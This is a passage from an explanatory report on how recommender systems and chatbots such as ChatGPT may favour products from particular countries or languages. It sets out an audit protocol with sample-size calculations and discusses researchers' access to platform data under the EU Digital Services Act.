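When asked in English, ChatGPT named international products instead, such as FreshBooks, Wave and QuickBooks. It evidently had the information to do better, because in two of the six English answers in Tallinn it noted that the user was in Estonia and that tax rules favoured a local product, then recommended five foreign ones.

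Language and location had different effects. Asking in Turkish from Berlin produced an answer in Turkish that recommended mostly German suppliers. Asking in Russian from Tallinn gave an intermediate result, with an Estonian supplier in four of six runs, an international one in all six, and a Russian one in none.

The default recommendations for English speakers included products from outside the United States. FreshBooks and Wave are from Canada, and Xero, another frequent recommendation, is from New Zealand. This mix fits the influence of a dominant language better than a preference for the home country of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Language may also explain some of the tilt toward American brands that Rienecker and colleagues found in their brand audit, including DeepSeek's, because they asked every question in English.

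Asking in the local language doesn't always help. When Żatuchin asked about project management software, no domestic supplier appeared in any language, although Germany and Estonia have some. Żatuchin suggests that language matters most where national rules shape the product, as they do in accounting. That explanation is based on two product categories, and Żatuchin works for Rankfor.AI, a company whose business is AI recommendations. Films have no equivalent of tax rules, so it is unclear which category they would resemble.

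In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked American, Chinese and French models about food, festivals and manners. They found that asking in Chinese shifted the bias towards East Asia without removing it. Their measurements depended heavily on which model judged the answers. One model classified 10% of GPT-4o's English answers as free of cultural bias, while another classified 99% that way.

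Chatbots' answers also change from one attempt to the next. In Żatuchin's test, the top recommendation changed across six identical runs for four of six types of software. Many researchers test chatbots through developer interfaces, whose answers may differ from what consumers see. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini in September 2026, through both the public websites and the developer interfaces. For the same question, ChatGPT's two versions shared on average only 12% of their cited websites, and Gemini's shared 15%.

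Both of these recent tests used only systems from American companies. No one appears to have published a comparison of the film, music or product recommendations that American and Chinese models current in late 2026 give when asked in both English and Chinese.

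## How to design a test that separates home-country effects from other causes

Most of the studies so far measured a skew without changing its possible cause. To separate the causes, a test has to change one and keep the rest fixed. A protocol for this has four steps, which platform staff and outside researchers can follow in the same order, though some tests in the last step need access to the platform's own systems.

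### Step 1: state the harm with people in the market

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) proposes starting an audit from a concrete risk scenario. From a scenario such as "People in B who join the service and like local dramas see few of them in their first week", researchers can work out which accounts to create, which lists to save and for how long. A-claim such as "The video service is biased towards country A" is too vague to test.

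People in country B should supply the test scenario, because a team in country A may guess wrong about what concerns them. Parents in Bishkek worried about Russian videos, so an audit that counted only American videos would have missed their concern. Testers should ask viewers and studios separately, since their complaints may differ.

### Step 2: fix the choices in advance

Before collecting data, researchers should write down the baseline, the source of country labels, the length of the lists and the smallest difference that would matter. In the music experiments, changing the labels or the list length reversed a result, so anyone who makes these choices after seeing the data can pick the answer they prefer. For the complaint about local dramas, a reasonable baseline is the local share of the titles people in B find through search. At least two people from B should label the titles, using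 a rule for co-productions set beforehand.

The plan should also name one main comparison, because seven independent tests that each have a 5% risk of a false alarm have about a 30% chance of producing at least one.

The number of accounts also has to be settled now. Suppose researchers want to tell a local share of 25% in one group of accounts from 30% in another. The standard formula is:

recommendations per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

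Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.21) / 0.0025, or about 1,250 recommendations per group.

That would be enough if every recommendation were independent, but if the first title on someone's home page is local, the second is more likely to be local too. With six titles per account and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the total has to be multiplied by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2, so each group needs about 2,500 recommendations, or about 420 accounts.

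Saving more titles from each account has limited benefit. If the correlation stays at 0.2, saving sixty titles per account reduces the requirement only to about 270 accounts, and no number of titles brings it below about 250. Detecting a difference half as large, 25% against 27.5%, takes about 1,600 accounts per group. Testing whether a change has a bigger effect in B than in A requires four groups. If the two effects differ by five points, each group needs about twice as many accounts as in a two-group test of a five-point difference, or roughly 3,300 in total.

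Under the same assumptions, the home-page test in Kyrgyzstan, with 232 trials of six videos at each site, could reliably detect a difference of about seven points between the capital and the village, but it could easily have missed a difference of five.

The correlation of 0.2 is itself a guess. A pilot with a few dozen identical accounts would provide a better figure.

### Step 3: measure the skew and check who owns the titles

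Researchers then measure local share, exposure and accuracy in A, B and several other countries, without changing the recommender. If local titles in B do as well in recommendations as in searches, the complaint about exposure has little support, though accuracy could still be poor.

A skew towards A's titles may also have a commercial cause. *Dynamic Recommendation Bias* (Drugov and Jeon, 2026) models a subscription service that offers both its own productions and other companies' work. Even if the service pays studios a fixed fee, so that extra viewing costs it nothing, it can gain by promoting its own productions because this strengthens its position in future negotiations. If the video service makes most of its own films in A, that strategy would look like a preference for A.

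To test whether ownership explains the extra places, researchers can compare the service's own productions with licensed titles from the same country. If only the service's own films get extra places, ownership is the likelier explanation. This could still be a home-country effect in a broad sense, since a company based in B would probably have produced more films there, but retraining the model would not remove it. Ownership is only one such motive. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) distinguishes fifteen objectives that can lead a platform away from giving independent advice, including selling prominent places and learning about users' preferences.

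### Step 4: change one thing at a time

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause of a low local share in B. "Home country" here means only the design choices made in A, because the head start in data needs a separate test. The regional language is that of a large neighbour, not of A.

| Test | Home country | Market size | Regional language | User demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
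| Retrain with countries weighted equally | Little change | Local share rises | Little change if several countries share the language | Little change |
| Retrain without A's data | Little change | Local share rises | Little change | Little change |
| Move an account from A to B, keeping its language | Little change | Little change | Little change | List moves towards what people in B choose |
| Switch an account in B from the neighbour's language to B's | Little change | Little change | Local share rises | List moves towards what speakers of B's language choose |
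| Compare platforms from A and C in B | Each favours its own country's titles | Both favour the largest market's titles | Both favour the neighbour's titles | Both match what people choose |
| Withhold personalisation from a random group in each market | Personalisation lowers local share everywhere except in A | It lowers local share most in small markets | It lowers local share where people understand the neighbour's language | It moves lists towards what people search for |
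| Replace A's settings with ones chosen in B | Local share rises | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Only two of the tests, comparing platforms and withholding personalisation, should give a different result for each of the four explanations. Even those results can overlap in practice, since a small market may also be one where people understand a neighbour's language. Each of the other tests can't distinguish between at least two of the explanations. The retraining tests, for example, can identify market size but can't tell the other three apart. Several causes may also operate at once, so a test will often remove only part of the skew.

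### Retraining and new settings

If A supplies nine times as many records as B, weighting the two equally makes each record from B count nine times as much as one from A. If B's local share then rises, the volume of A's data was holding it down. The rise doesn't show whether A has more data because A is larger or because the service launched there first.

Weighting each country by its number of *potential* viewers can separate these. In the two-film example, A had 900 users and B had 100, and film X led film Y by 0.23 in the pooled click rates. Suppose A has only twice as many potential viewers as B. With weights of two to one, X's lead falls to 0.07, so most of the original lead came from the head start and would count as a home-country effect.

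Removing A's data altogether also leaves the model with only a tenth of its records. In the music simulation, less accurate models tended to favour internationally popular tracks, so a model with too little data could recommend fewer local titles for that reason alone. The fair comparison is with a second model trained on a random tenth of all records, which has the same amount of data but includes some from A. Staff should repeat this with more than one type of model, since training on a single country sometimes raised the local share of music and sometimes lowered it.

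The settings test most directly checks for assumptions built into the design. Staff keep the data fixed and replace A's labels, signal weights or sign-up list with versions that a team in B has chosen from evidence there. They should also try the new settings together with the new data weights, because the combined gain can be larger than the sum of the separate gains. Suppose the local share is 25% at first, 29% with equal weighting alone, 27% with B's settings alone and 35% with both. The separate gains add up to six points, but the combined gain is ten.

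### Location, language and platforms of different origin

Outside researchers can use test accounts to vary location or language. If they count only titles available in both places, differences between the catalogues can't produce the result. Language needs more care because a platform can infer it from the interface setting, the wording of a search or the viewing history, so each of these signals needs its own test. For example, YouTube still returned mostly Russian videos for words shared by Kyrgyz and Russian when the browser was set to Kyrgyz.

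Comparing platforms is also possible from outside, but two platforms differ in much more than their home countries. In the tests of shopping advice, two American language models differed from each other almost ninefold on one question. A convincing comparison needs several platforms from each country and a result that crosses over:

| In country B | Titles from A | Titles from C |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms from A | 50% | 10% |
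| Platforms from C | 35% | 25% |

Titles from country A lead on both countries' platforms, perhaps because people like them or because A makes more of them. Each country's titles also do 15 points better on its own platforms than on the other's, and this difference is the evidence for a home-country effect. Researchers would still have to check that the platforms' catalogues don't differ in the same way.

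A platform's home country is often also its largest source of data, which makes it hard to tell apart the explanations in the first two columns of the table of predictions. TikTok is a useful exception because it is Chinese-owned but doesn't operate in mainland China, so a preference for Chinese videos could not come from a large home audience.

### Withholding personalisation

The company replaces the personalised list with a simpler one for a random group in each market, as Twitter did with its chronological feed. The group in B should get the most popular titles in B, because a list of worldwide hits would bring A's influence back in.

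An unsorted catalogue would be no better. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, argue that an unfiltered set of options is generally not a useful benchmark, because selecting and ordering are part of what a platform provides. Pires et al. (2025), in *Recommender systems and competitive harm*, cite research by Donnelly and colleagues, who found that some personalisation improved outcomes for everyone involved compared with a best-seller list. Because a popularity list may serve people worse than personalised recommendations, the control group should be no larger than the sample-size calculation requires.

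Outsiders have a partial substitute in the EU. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems* reproduces the wording, which doesn't specify what that version should show. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers in several countries to one version or the other and compare what the volunteers see.

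Each volunteer should use only one of the two versions. The European Data Protection Board advises in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that a platform should stop collecting and processing data to profile someone while the version without profiling is on. If platforms follow this advice, a volunteer who switches back will have a gap in their history, which could affect the personalised list.

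### When studios respond to the ranking

In their October 2026 paper on harm to competition, Franck and Peitz separate four questions that also apply to home-country effects: how to measure visibility and its effect on choices, what to compare the current system with, what drives the unequal treatment, and whether that treatment causes the supposed harm. Retraining and the other tests in step 4 mainly address the third question. Even if these tests show that A's settings push local dramas down the list, the harm to viewers depends on whether people in B would have watched and enjoyed those dramas.

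Franck and Peitz also warn that the result can depend on whether the comparison holds the market fixed or lets businesses adjust to the new ranking. The estimated effect on welfare may change sign.

Suppose a new rule moves local dramas up the list in B. With the current catalogue, viewers finish 48% of the recommended titles instead of 50%, because some of the dramas suit them less well. Two years later, B's studios have used their larger audience to finance better dramas, and viewers finish 54%. The first comparison counts against the rule and the second supports it. The later result could also be worse than the first if studios with guaranteed places made less effort.

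Retraining on old records or running short tests with random groups of users would measure only the first result. Studios respond to their total audience, so applying the new rule to half the viewers in B would not show how studios would react to a full launch. To measure that reaction, the company would have to introduce the rule in some countries before others and follow both groups long enough for new productions to appear.

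### What researchers can demand by law

Only a platform can retrain its own model, replace its settings or assign its users at random. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives outsiders a right to some of the data such tests produce, but only from services that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, these include services from American, Chinese and European companies, and the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026. The rules cover platforms that host other people's content, so they exclude services like Netflix, which licenses or produces what it shows.

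Prighter's *Article 40 Data access and scrutiny* gives the text, which provides two routes:

- **Public data.** Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can ask a platform directly for data that is publicly accessible on its service. Counts of videos by language, for example, would help to settle how much of YouTube's skew in a country comes from supply.
- **Non-public data.** Researchers at universities and other research organisations can apply to become "vetted" for a particular project. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides, and then requests the data from the platform.

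The second route could be very valuable. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of what researchers may request, including records of what individual users saw and did, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of tests on new features. Breaking the test results down by country could reveal launches that raised the worldwide average but made results worse in small markets.

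However, Article 40 covers access to data and doesn't let researchers order a new experiment. If they request the results of a retraining that nobody has run, the platform may object that it doesn't have the data. Regulators, unlike researchers, can also require a platform to explain how its recommender systems work and how it tests them.

The research must also concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to fundamental rights, elections or children. Weak moderation in Polish fits this requirement more easily than a low share of Polish songs. The EU focus also makes it hard to get the home-market data needed for comparison when the platform is American. Zalando, a German online shop on the list, would be easier to study because its home market is inside the EU.

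### How access has worked so far

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe how their team applied for TikTok data on paid political content the day the application portal opened, 28 October 2025. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, on five of seven counts. The team failed to establish that they qualified because their proof of university positions was not in one of the regulator's official languages. The regulator also found that they had not sufficiently justified the data and time periods they requested.

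Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that an application is a legal procedure with a much higher burden of proof than a grant proposal, and they advise involving a university's lawyers and data security staff from the start. Researchers who fix their protocol in advance should find the application easier to justify, since they will already have specified which records each comparison needs and how many.

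Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Weller also said that researchers must apply separately for each platform, which makes comparing platforms from different countries more work. Applicants don't have to be based in the EU.

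Access to public data has a longer record of enforcement. The European Commission has fined X and accepted binding commitments from AliExpress. According to Weller, platforms still disagree about which data count as public. Outside the EU, researchers have lost some of their tools. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter ended its free research interface for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later.

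The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish risk assessments and independent audits each year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduced a searchable library of them on 1 December. Searching it for a country or language is a quick way to find out whether a platform reports having examined that market.

Outsiders can also run the retraining tests on their own model. In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) trained a recommender on data from nearly 40,000 X users. The model learned to place users on a left-right scale using only the content they shared. The researchers then altered that part of the model and examined how the recommendations changed.

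A similar study of countries could collect viewing histories from volunteers in A and B, train a model on them and vary the weight given to each country's data. Deleting the field that records a user's country would not be enough to hide it from the model, because a model that can infer users' politics from what they share can probably infer their nationality from what they watch. The results would show what a standard model does with such data, but the platform's own model could behave differently.
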